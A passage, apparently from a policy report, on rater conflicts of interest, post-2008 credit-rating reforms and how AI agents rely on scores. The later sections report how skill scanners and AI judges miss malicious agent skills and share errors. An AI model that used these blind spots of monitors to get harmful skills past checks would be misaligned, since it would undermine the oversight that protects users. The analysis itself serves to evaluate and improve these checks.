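Charging investors for ratings also fails to remove the bias when a rule makes high ratings valuable to them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors paid for its corporate bond ratings, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Investors whose capital requirements depend on a bond's rating want both a high yield and a high grade. A relying party can therefore want an inflated rating as much as the rated party does, and life insurers that use private ratings are in this position.

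A rater's owners, like its customers, can influence its ratings. From 2001 to 2010, the investment companies Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider where the shareholders had held larger stakes for longer.

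Issuer-pays still has defenders, including the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, which argues that it gives a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings. It cites, among other evidence, the finding that lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted more often than higher-rated ones even in the financial crisis. This shows that the ratings ranked securities in roughly the right order, but that doesn't help a relying party with a fixed threshold. A gate at BBB-minus works only if BBB-minus reflects the expected level of risk, and ratings can all be too high even when their order is correct.

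### Who pays for ratings of AI

Raters of AI do not yet have a standard business model. Organisations that assess the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems are usually funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Most private assessors are very small non-profits. The paper estimates that METR, which tests what AI models can do, has 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, has 15 to 20. Governments also fund some testing. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

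An assessor that takes no money from developers, such as one funded by philanthropic grants, may still depend on them for access. It needs a company's permission to test a model before release or examine internal safeguards, and developers negotiate the terms of each assessment privately. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to soften or withhold findings so that they can test the next model. Raters that work mainly from public documents, such as SaferAI, which grades developers' published safety frameworks, avoid most of this pressure but have less information.

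Scores for agents and agent tools often come from companies that mainly sell something else. Snyk and Socket, which audit skills for Vercel's hub, sell security software to developers, and the third auditor, Gen, owns the Norton antivirus brand. VirusTotal, which scans skills for ClawHub, belongs to Google. These companies do not depend on fees from skill authors, so issuer-pays bias is less of a worry. But a security company benefits when customers think the market is dangerous, and it may hesitate to give a large customer a bad score. Hlido, which scores agents, sells tools to programmers, some of whom may build the agents it scores.

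These interests are reasons to look for bias, but public evidence that any of them has changed a score is lacking. An operator could check for bias by comparing the scores a rater gives its customers with the scores other raters give those customers, as Jiang and colleagues did for bonds. That requires raters to disclose their customers.

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose such financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Their main concern about having the audited company pay is that auditors competing for contracts will start approving whatever their clients do. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, funds run by regulators, industry-wide charges, and payments from business users in high-risk sectors,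 but recommend none yet because evidence on how well these work is scarce. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, though not an obvious one in any particular payment model.

A pooled fund would break the link between one developer's payment and one auditor's verdict. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An assessor would not lose funding for annoying one company, but it could still lose funding for annoying all of them if the contributing companies also decided who received grants.

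The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding and to protect assessors' independence. The paper argues that safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. That is somewhat overstated, since government institutes also test models, but companies still control most access to them.

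### Licensed private verifiers

American lawmakers are considering a system in which private firms would certify AI developers. The government would set safety goals and license these firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to check whether developers met the goals. Supporters such as the non-profit Fathom argue, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, that government can't keep pace with the technology and that companies shouldn't grade themselves.

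AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes three legislative efforts involving IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed in 2026. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews.

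AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so verifiers would compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The legal benefits of certification could make this worse, because a certificate that helps in court is valuable even if nobody believes it. Similarly, a high private rating lowers an insurer's capital requirement even when investors demand a higher yield. A developer that could approach all five of Connecticut's verifiers and show only the best result would benefit even if all five were honest.

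The comparison with rating agencies is inexact because a state can revoke an IVO's licence. In the example at the start, the rater with $4 million of future business gained by inflating a score to win a $300,000 contract, because a 5% chance of discovery made the expected loss only $200,000. If a regulator rechecked enough certificates to raise that chance to 20%, and revoked the licence of any verifier it caught, the expected loss would rise to $800,000 and inflating the score would no longer be profitable. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the regulator having the skill and money to recheck the verifiers' work, but the case for private verifiers starts from the premise that government lacks much of that skill.

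Commercial auditors share some of these concerns. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about independent assessments under a White House agreement on AI, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors could help her firm against less qualified competitors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

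### Liability insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers would replace the rater chosen by the developer with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money when it underestimates a risk. Suppose it covers a tool maker for up to $10 million and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year. Claims then cost $200,000 a year on average. If a flattering assessment puts the chance at 1%, the insurer charges too little and loses about $100,000 a year. If the assessment puts it at 3%, the insurer charges too much and can lose the customer to a better-informed competitor. An issuer-paid rater would collect the same fee whether the estimate was 1%, 2% or 3%.

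Insurers may also have more reason to prevent accidents than the companies they insure. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire-resistant houses, which also protect the neighbours. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from that protection, which an individual homeowner ignores.

Insurance also makes customers less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect, called moral hazard. Insurers can charge risky customers more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse cover. But Trout also collects cases in which insurers charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that competes for customers by asking few questions has much the same problem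 as a lenient rater.

Trout therefore doubts that an ordinary insurance market would work for frontier AI. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by its customers, that covers a few major developers against catastrophic risks. The law would have to require this cover and bar each developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research.

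The most immediate weakness is that many insurers don't want to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer said the technology was too opaque.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. The think tank adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price the risk without gaining the means to verify and reduce it. Insurance would give someone a reason to pay for honest assessments, but insurers need those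 assessments before they will offer coverage.

Insurers also have little reason to look for ways to prevent losses they don't cover. If the tool in the example caused $500 million of harm, the insurer would pay $10 million, or 2%. Trout's single insurer for catastrophic risks is meant to deal with this problem, and would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer. But every developer would then depend on one organisation's judgement of what is safe, so a single mistake in that judgement could affect all of them.

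Insurance may help less with the ratings that agents consult most often, those of skills, tools and other agents. Trout finds that insurers can do less to improve safety where the risks are small or fall on a product's own customers, because companies already lose business when their products fail. That reasoning assumes customers notice the failures and leave, but an agent that checks only the score would keep buying until the score fell.

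## What the rating reforms after 2008 achieved

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried both to improve credit ratings and to reduce reliance on them. Achieving one aim doesn't achieve the other, because a more accurate rating can still cause a cliff effect if many contracts refer to the same grade, and investors don't improve ratings by ignoring them. According to the Financial Stability Board's overview *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings*, firms had relied on ratings instead of analysing credit risk themselves, and the rating agencies' flawed incentives made the problem worse. The evidence on both aims comes from finance, so its implications for AI agents are inferences.

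### The Financial Stability Board's plan

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) aimed to end mechanical reliance on credit rating agency (CRA) ratings without abolishing them. It called on regulators to remove ratings from their rules wherever possible, or replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. It also called on banks and investors to make their own credit assessments, in which a rating could still be one input.

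These changes depend on each other. While a rule accepts a rating, a bank gains little by hiring analysts to check it. But if the regulator removes the rating from the rule before the bank has analysts, the bank will either guess or keep using the rating informally. The FSB's *Roadmap and workshop for reducing reliance on CRA ratings* (2012) therefore set up two parallel tracks. Regulators would rewrite their rules, giving firms a reason to assess risk themselves, and supervisors would encourage or require firms to develop that ability, which they needed before mechanical reliance could end safely. Regulators had until mid-2013 to list their references to ratings and until mid-2014 to propose alternatives, and firms had until the end of 2015 to switch.

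In its 2010 principles, the FSB suggested several ways for supervisors to make banks assess credit risk themselves. Supervisors could require a bank to assess every large exposure, limit the share of its portfolio that relied on ratings alone, or demand extra capital for anything it had not assessed. A small bank would need to examine only the holdings that could seriously affect it. The FSB also recognised that a bank has a motive to overrate its own assets, and wanted supervisors to guard against internal ratings that were higher than the agencies'.

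The FSB asked firms to stop using downgrades as automatic triggers for large collateral demands like those AIG faced. It preferred frequent payments, ideally daily, that follow market prices. If a position loses $1 million a day for 20 days, the firm pays $1 million each day instead of $20 million on the day of a downgrade. This removes the sudden demand caused by a downgrade, but a firm can still run out of money. Falling prices were draining AIG's cash even before its downgrades.

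### Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act

The United States acted first and more bluntly. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their regulations and required them to "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings". Each agency had to substitute a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate, but Congress did not make removal conditional on finding a good replacement.

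Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, argues that the ban did not fit the problem. If the problem is that investors rely on ratings too much, some reliance is acceptable, and he compares the ban to fighting obesity by making everyone stop eating.

Regulators struggled to find a replacement for credit ratings. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) describes a debate about what a good replacement would need. It should measure risk reliably, treat different kinds of debt consistently, adjust quickly when a borrower weakens, adapt to new products and be simple enough for a small bank to use. Participants pointed out that credit ratings already had these qualities. The acting head of the agency that supervises national banks asked Congress to let regulators keep ratings and require further analysis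 where a rating might give an incomplete picture, but Section 939A stayed in force.

Soroushian sorts the substitutes into written definitions of creditworthiness, models that a regulator prescribes, and classifications by third parties other than rating agencies. Definitions were the most common. Mollengarden's comparison of five rules before and after Section 939A shows how much the results varied.

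| Agency | What the rule covers | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Foreign banks that may hold futures customers' money | More than $1 billion of capital, or one of the two highest ratings | More than $1 billion of capital |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Assets that foreign banks must keep on deposit | Investment-grade rating | Issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
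| National Credit Union Administration | Checks that credit unions make on brokers | Consider rating agencies' reports, among other evidence | Consider "external assessments of creditworthiness", among other evidence |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Investments by the Federal Home Loan Banks | Investment-grade rating | "Investment quality" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Assets that foreign banks may pledge | Short-term rating of P-1 or P-2 | Same as before in 2017, with a change proposed in 2016 |

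The futures regulator removed the rating criterion without replacing it, so a foreign bank with a top rating but only $900 million of capital no longer qualifies, while a weak bank with $2 billion does. The credit union regulator's new wording means almost the same as the old, since a credit rating is an external assessment of creditworthiness.

Definitions also tend to be circular. Under the Comptroller's rule, an issuer has adequate capacity to pay if its risk of default is low and the bank expects full and timely repayment. The rule gives the bank no method for reaching that conclusion. Soroushian adds that the company making the decision benefits from calling its assets safe, so the regulator must be able to recognise a wrong decision.

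Degrees of risk are also hard to express in words. Basel II sorted corporate bonds into four classes by rating, but the American version of its successor, Basel III, has only one class, with a risk weight of 100%. A bank therefore needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to any company, whether it is rated AAA or B. The single class removes the jumps in required capital between classes, but also any capital advantage from lending to safer companies.

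### A money market rule from old text to new

Rule 2a-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs money market funds, which try to keep each share worth exactly $1. Mollengarden traces how the SEC spent more than four years rewriting the rule.

Under the old text, a fund could buy a security only if it matured within 397 days and had one of the two highest short-term grades, normally from two recognised agencies. An unrated security could qualify if it was of comparable quality. No more than 3% of the fund's assets could be in securities with the second-highest grade. The fund's board also had to find that each security posed minimal credit risk, using evidence beyond the rating. When the SEC first put ratings into the rule in 1983, some firms wanted it to depend only on the board's judgement and others only on ratings, so the SEC required both. The rule was therefore mechanical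 only in excluding securities, since a board could reject a top-rated security but could not buy one that the agencies had graded too low.

In March 2011 the SEC proposed that the board, instead of using the grades, decide whether a security posed minimal credit risk and then whether its issuer had the "highest capacity" to meet its short-term obligations. Securities that passed only the first test would fall under the 3% limit. Fund companies objected that neither they nor the SEC could reliably tell the two levels apart.

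In July 2014 the SEC dropped the two levels and proposed a single requirement that included an "exceptionally strong capacity" to pay. It cited the rating agencies' own definitions to illustrate which securities would qualify. Companies said they could not distinguish this standard from minimal credit risk, so the SEC dropped that standard too.

The final text, adopted in September 2015, lets a fund buy a security that matures within 397 days if the board finds that it poses minimal credit risk. The SEC did not define "minimal credit risk" but listed factors for boards to consider: the issuer's financial condition, its sources of cash, its ability to cope with future shocks, and the strength of its industry and its position there. Funds must now review every security continuously, whereas the old rule made them reassess a security after events such as a downgrade. The word "downgrade" now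 appears only as an example of an event that funds can use in stress tests.

Mollengarden thinks the SEC satisfied the letter of Section 939A but left things much as they were. The SEC itself expected the new monitoring requirement to change little, and said that funds would in practice still have to watch for downgrades. He suggests that vague standards may even push funds towards ratings, because a rating is one of the few objective things a fund can show an inspector. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what funds would do.

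A fund board that thinks the agencies have underrated an issuer can now buy its debt, so the rule no longer makes anyone rely on ratings mechanically. But the ratings also set a minimum standard, and the SEC's inspection staff had warned before Dodd-Frank that it was unclear how a rule without them would keep funds in the safest securities.

### Prescribed models and other third parties

A prescribed model gives definite answers, but they can be late or wrong. For securitised debt, federal bank regulators replaced ratings with the Simplified Supervisory Formula Approach. Its inputs include the riskiness of the underlying loans, the order in which each slice absorbs losses, and the share of loans at least 90 days overdue. For $100 million of a slice that absorbs losses between 20% and 30% of a pool of ordinary company loans, the formula requires about $1.8 million of capital while every borrower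 is paying on time, and about $13.7 million if 10% of the loans fall 90 days behind.

Soroushian objects that the formula responds only after borrowers have missed payments, whereas one that used unemployment or house prices might respond sooner. Banks also have a strong incentive to game such models, as they gamed the rating agencies' models before the crisis. Regulators try to limit this by making each bank choose one approach and apply it to all its securitisations.

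Turning to another third party can bring back the old problems. Bank regulators adopted country risk grades from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for loans to foreign governments. The OECD produces those grades to set minimum charges on government-backed export credit. It warns that they do not measure the risk of lending to a government and should not be compared with the agencies' ratings.

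State insurance regulators hired the asset managers PIMCO in 2009 and BlackRock in 2010 to model losses on mortgage securities, and by 2015 BlackRock was doing all of this work. The regulators chose the economic scenarios, but they now depended on one firm's modelling instead of ratings from several agencies. An error in that modelling could affect the capital of every insurer that held these securities. Soroushian adds that regulators need to check that such a firm does not use what it learns from this work in its own investment business.

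### The warning about substitutes

The FSB had seen this danger and, in a peer review of its members' plans (FSB, 2014), warned regulators against replacing ratings with a few other measures, such as the price of insuring a company's debt. If all banks watched the same price, they could sell together when it moved, as they had after downgrades. Ravi Menon, who chaired the committee that oversaw the review, said in an FSB press release (2014) that the objective was "not to eradicate CRA ratings but to promote sound judgement".

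The review found that the United States had made the most progress, but that very few other countries had proposed anything to replace ratings. The FSB expected most firms to miss the 2015 deadline. Banks' own models were not an easy replacement for ratings, because international regulators had found that banks' capital figures varied partly for reasons unrelated to risk.

Ratings also persisted in private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements, which regulators do not write. The FSB cited a survey of pension funds in which every fund used ratings and more than 90% had formal guidelines directing their use. The funds said the main obstacle to removing ratings was the lack of suitable alternatives.

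Even in the United States, removing references to credit ratings took almost 13 years. According to the SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, the agency finished five of its six sets of changes between 2011 and 2015 and the last in June 2023. *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the last change as the SEC's third attempt in 15 years. State insurance regulators still rely heavily on ratings because Section 939A binds only federal agencies.

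Regulation M restricts firms selling a new security from buying it at the same time, because their purchases could push up its price. It used to exempt investment-grade bonds, which are harder to manipulate because they trade mainly on their yield and creditworthiness. The new exemption for ordinary bonds applies if the issuer's modeled chance of default over the next 12 months is 0.055% or less, according to *SEC Adopts Amendments to Remove References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The lead manager of the sale makes the calculation. The SEC designed the new standard to limit evasion and manipulation, according to a commissioner's statement, SEC (2023).

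The new test still uses a single cutoff, so an issuer at 0.054% is exempt and one at 0.056% is not, whatever else the manager knows about the company. The rule has replaced mechanical reliance on a rating agency with mechanical reliance on a model. The harm is probably small here, because failing the test restricts trading during a sale but does not force any investor to sell.

### The European Union's conditions

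The European Union acted later, with a 2013 regulation that requires financial institutions to make their own credit assessments and not to rely solely or mechanistically on ratings. The regulation also required the EU's financial supervisors to remove, where appropriate, references to ratings in their guidelines that could cause such reliance. The EU aimed to remove all regulatory uses of ratings from its laws by 1 January 2020, if it had found and implemented suitable alternatives. The European Commission had to report on progress by the end of 2015, after receiving ESMA's *Technical advice on reducing sole and mechanistic reliance on external credit ratings* (2015).

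De Pascalis considers the EU approach closer to the FSB's than the American one, because the EU made deleting references to ratings conditional on having alternatives. This condition meant that regulators didn't have to replace the old grades with new terms for the same thing, but it also let them keep using ratings for as long as no alternative seemed good enough. The 2020 date for deletion has passed, and EU capital rules still use ratings to set the risk weights for many bank loans.

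The difference is clearest in money market funds. The SEC deleted its rating threshold, whereas EU supervisors kept theirs but made it only a trigger for reassessment. Under the EU version, a downgrade still serves as a warning without requiring a particular response, but a manager can treat the reassessment as a formality.

### Whether ratings got better

Dodd-Frank also tried to improve ratings, mainly by making mistakes more expensive for the agencies. The agencies had long argued in court that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Under the new law, an investor can bring a fraud case by showing that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security reasonably. The SEC can also suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings in that class are inaccurate.

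One provision, which made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in a bond's registration documents, backfired almost at once. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities. An SEC commissioner's June 2023 *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* treats that relief as still in effect and lists the issuer-pays conflict of interest as unresolved.

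In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang examined whether corporate bond ratings improved after the law took effect in July 2010. They compared 18,606 announcements from before that date with 8,019 from afterwards, all made by Moody's, S&P and Fitch about American companies outside finance between January 2006 and May 2012. Their statistical models allowed for differences in companies' size, debt, profits and share price volatility.

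For otherwise similar companies, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the law. The odds of a false warning, defined as a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability by about 14 percentage points. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the law and 0.65% after it. Share prices showed a similar but statistically weaker change, and reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

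Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency may be sued if it gives a high grade to a company that defaults, but is unlikely to be sued if it gives a low grade to a company that survives. Agencies therefore protect themselves with lower grades, and investors, knowing this, take downgrades less seriously. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high after the law as before.

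The measure of false warnings is the weakest part of the study. About 0.6% of companies rated BB default within a year, so a perfectly accurate BB rating would count as a false warning more than 99% of the time. The measure therefore mostly counts speculative-grade ratings and shows little about their accuracy. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default, but most speculative-grade companies also survive two years.

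Without the statistical adjustments, the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as companies recovered from the recession, so the result depends on how well the models account for that recovery. To test this, Dimitrov and colleagues looked at ratings after the 2001 recession. They also became stricter, but not especially in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which supports the researchers' explanation.

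The price evidence does not depend on the definition of a false warning. However, rating changes after the law also covered fewer notches, which would reduce price reactions whatever the agencies' motives. The study gives good evidence that agencies became more cautious and weaker evidence that their ratings became less useful. It gives no evidence that the law made corporate ratings more accurate, and it does not cover the mortgage securities whose ratings had failed.

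The agencies' caution matters more where reliance is mechanical. Bond investors could allow for the new strictness, and the smaller price falls suggest that they did, but a rating trigger in a contract takes effect whatever the reason for the downgrade. If an agency fears a lawsuit and cuts a sound company to BB-plus, a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds must sell, just as it would if the company were in trouble. Penalising raters only for ratings that are too generous can therefore do more harm if lawmakers leave the triggers in place.

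### What carries over to AI agents

An agent can keep relying on a score after its operator deletes the threshold. Replacing "hire only if the score is at least 70" with "hire only trustworthy agents" resembles the SEC's change to the money market rule. The hiring agent then has to decide what counts as trustworthy. If the score is the easiest evidence to find, the agent may apply its own threshold, which the operator never sees.

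The FSB's warning about substitutes also applies to AI agents. If 1,000 agents stop using a shared score and instead ask the same AI model to judge each candidate, that model becomes their shared rater, and its mistakes will affect all of them. The agents may still look independent because each writes its own reasons.

In one respect, agents can more easily meet the FSB's condition that firms must first be able to assess risk themselves. A bank had to hire and train analysts, whereas an agent can already read a report or run a test. When they know the odds, the strongest models also judge well whether a check is worthwhile. But agents need evidence to assess. The FSB also wanted issuers to disclose enough for investors to judge securities themselves, and agents lack an equivalent. Nearly all the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries came without proof that the reviewer had used the agent. Better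 disclosure by rated parties may therefore matter more for agents than better judgement.

Other parts of the reforms have no counterpart for agents, which have no common regulator. Section 939A applied to rules that federal agencies had written and could rewrite. Agents mostly rely on scores because of private choices, such as an operator's gate, a hub's install policy or a framework's default setting. Similarly, the FSB found that reliance on credit ratings persisted in private contracts and mandates. But a high score seldom gives an agent's operator a legal benefit comparable to an insurer's lower capital requirement, so most operators have less reason to want inflated scores.

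Rules for agents can also change faster than financial regulations. The SEC took almost 13 years to remove ratings from its rules, while an operator can rewrite a gate in minutes and a framework's developers can change the default for all their users in one release. That removes the main reason for a timetable as long as the FSB's, but a sudden change can cause a cliff effect. If a framework used by 1,000 agents dropped a rater overnight, a tool that only that rater had approved could lose all 1,000 customers the next day, even though neither the tool nor its score had changed. The FSB's advice to remove a rating only once a replacement works safely still applies, even if testing the replacement takes days instead of years.

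## Ways for agents to use ratings without depending on them

An agent may keep following a score after its operator removes the threshold, so the operator may do better to keep the score and limit the harm a wrong score can do. The operator can consult several raters, cap the agent's possible losses, use scores that are harder to manipulate, replace a single cutoff with graded responses, or have the agent check candidates itself. Only the agent's own checks add evidence other than ratings. The other measures leave the reliance mechanical but are meant to make it less dangerous.

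### Requiring several raters to agree

Suppose each rater misses 10% of bad tools and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows what an operator gains by consulting three raters.

| Rule | Bad tools admitted | Good tools refused |
|---|---|---|
| One rater must pass the tool | 10% | 5% |
| All three must pass it, with independent errors | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three must pass it, with independent errors | 2.8% | 0.7% |
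| Either three-rater rule, if the raters always agree | 10% | 5% |

If 20 of 1,000 tools are bad, requiring approval from three raters instead of one keeps out about two more bad tools but also refuses about 91 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if admitting a bad tool does at least 46 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Requiring approval from a majority of the three admits fewer bad tools and refuses fewer good ones than relying on a single rater. But three raters that always agree are no better than one, so the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

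For two raters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation r between their misses, the share of bad tools that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two raters each miss 10% of bad tools and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss the same 4.2% of bad tools, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

### Three scanners on one skill hub

Three scanners examine the same skills on ClawHub, which makes it possible to compare their results. In a snapshot of 67,453 skills, Koc and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 35,600. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, only slightly more than chance would produce.

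The scanners might make a good panel because they overlap so little. The next table uses Koc and colleagues' counts to show what would happen if ClawHub automatically blocked skills under three rules. The last column counts the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious in its final review.

| Block a skill if | Skills blocked | Malicious skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags it | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
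| At least two scanners flag it | 6,447 (9.6%) | 34 at most |
| Any scanner flags it | 35,600 (52.8%) | 156 |

The majority rule, which looked best in the invented example, does worst here because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in a skill's files, static analysis looks for risky patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power or hide what the skill does. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the final review called suspicious but only 7% of the malicious ones.

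The three scanners' misses on malicious skills were close to independent. If they had been fully independent, all three scanners would have missed 22% of the skills, and the actual figure was 24%. But two of the scanners missed 87% and 93% on their own, so they added little to VirusTotal. An operator therefore needs raters that make different mistakes and are each good at finding the same kind of fault. When raters cover different faults, a flag from the one that covers a fault should count even if the others find nothing.

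The disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right. An AI model, usually GPT-5.5, gave the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's lead may partly reflect how much weight the model gave VirusTotal's results. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver" standard because people have not checked them.

Scanners disagree partly because they describe the same behaviour differently. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that sends voice messages and puts an access token, which works like a password, in the text of a command. Snyk reported a serious risk to credentials and advised blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported that the skill did not warn its users, but passed it. Socket and Agent Trust Hub, from Gen, also passed it, and neither reported a problem with the token.

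Gao and colleagues translated four scanners' categories into one vocabulary and compared the scanners' reports on 386 skills. About 80% of the ways a skill might do harm still appeared in only one scanner's report, so differences in wording do not explain most of the disagreement. The figure was 82% when they ran three scanners on 317 skills known to be malicious.

Someone has to examine the skills to find out which scanners are right. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two reviewers with security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. An AI-based scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a human look, VirusTotal flagged 25% and static analysis flagged 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged.

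These percentages cover 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive, not the whole hub. The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite privacy, financial or similar concern, which is a much lower bar than malice. Even so, an operator can't treat three clean scans as proof that a skill is safe.

### Raters built on similar AI models

More raters now use language models to make their judgments, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

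Jo and colleagues later showed that such figures depend heavily on the baseline. Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it shared the mistake. The inflation was greatest for models from the same company. A rating service built on one company's model might therefore overrate agents that run on that company's models.

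Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 items, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so nine votes carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

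The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Many of the items also divide human readers, so a panel might do better on clearer questions.

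Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces how often they accept the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. In readings of the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated for pairs from different families (0.26) than for pairs from the same family (0.36), but the different-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs.

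An operator choosing a second rater should often prefer a more accurate one to one whose misses are less correlated with the first rater's. Under the formula for two raters, if each misses 10% of bad tools and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of bad tools get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%, while halving one rater's miss rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%.

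Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that works without knowing the right answers. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could test AI raters this way, but would miss a shared error if both raters rejected the true claim and accepted the false one, because each rater's answers would be consistent.

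An agent can know how often each pair of raters fails together and still not know how often all of them do. Suppose three raters each miss 10% of bad tools and each pair jointly misses 1%, as they would if they were independent. All three could still jointly miss anywhere from zero to 1% of bad tools, and that upper limit is ten times the 0.1% in the first table.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems. Chen compares the gap to a known weakness in the models used to price collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which also relied on correlations between pairs.

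Raters that publish numerical risk scores might share errors as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. But these correlations exaggerate the similarity, because each model's error is calculated by subtracting the same outcome from its forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information.

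### Capping what an agent can lose

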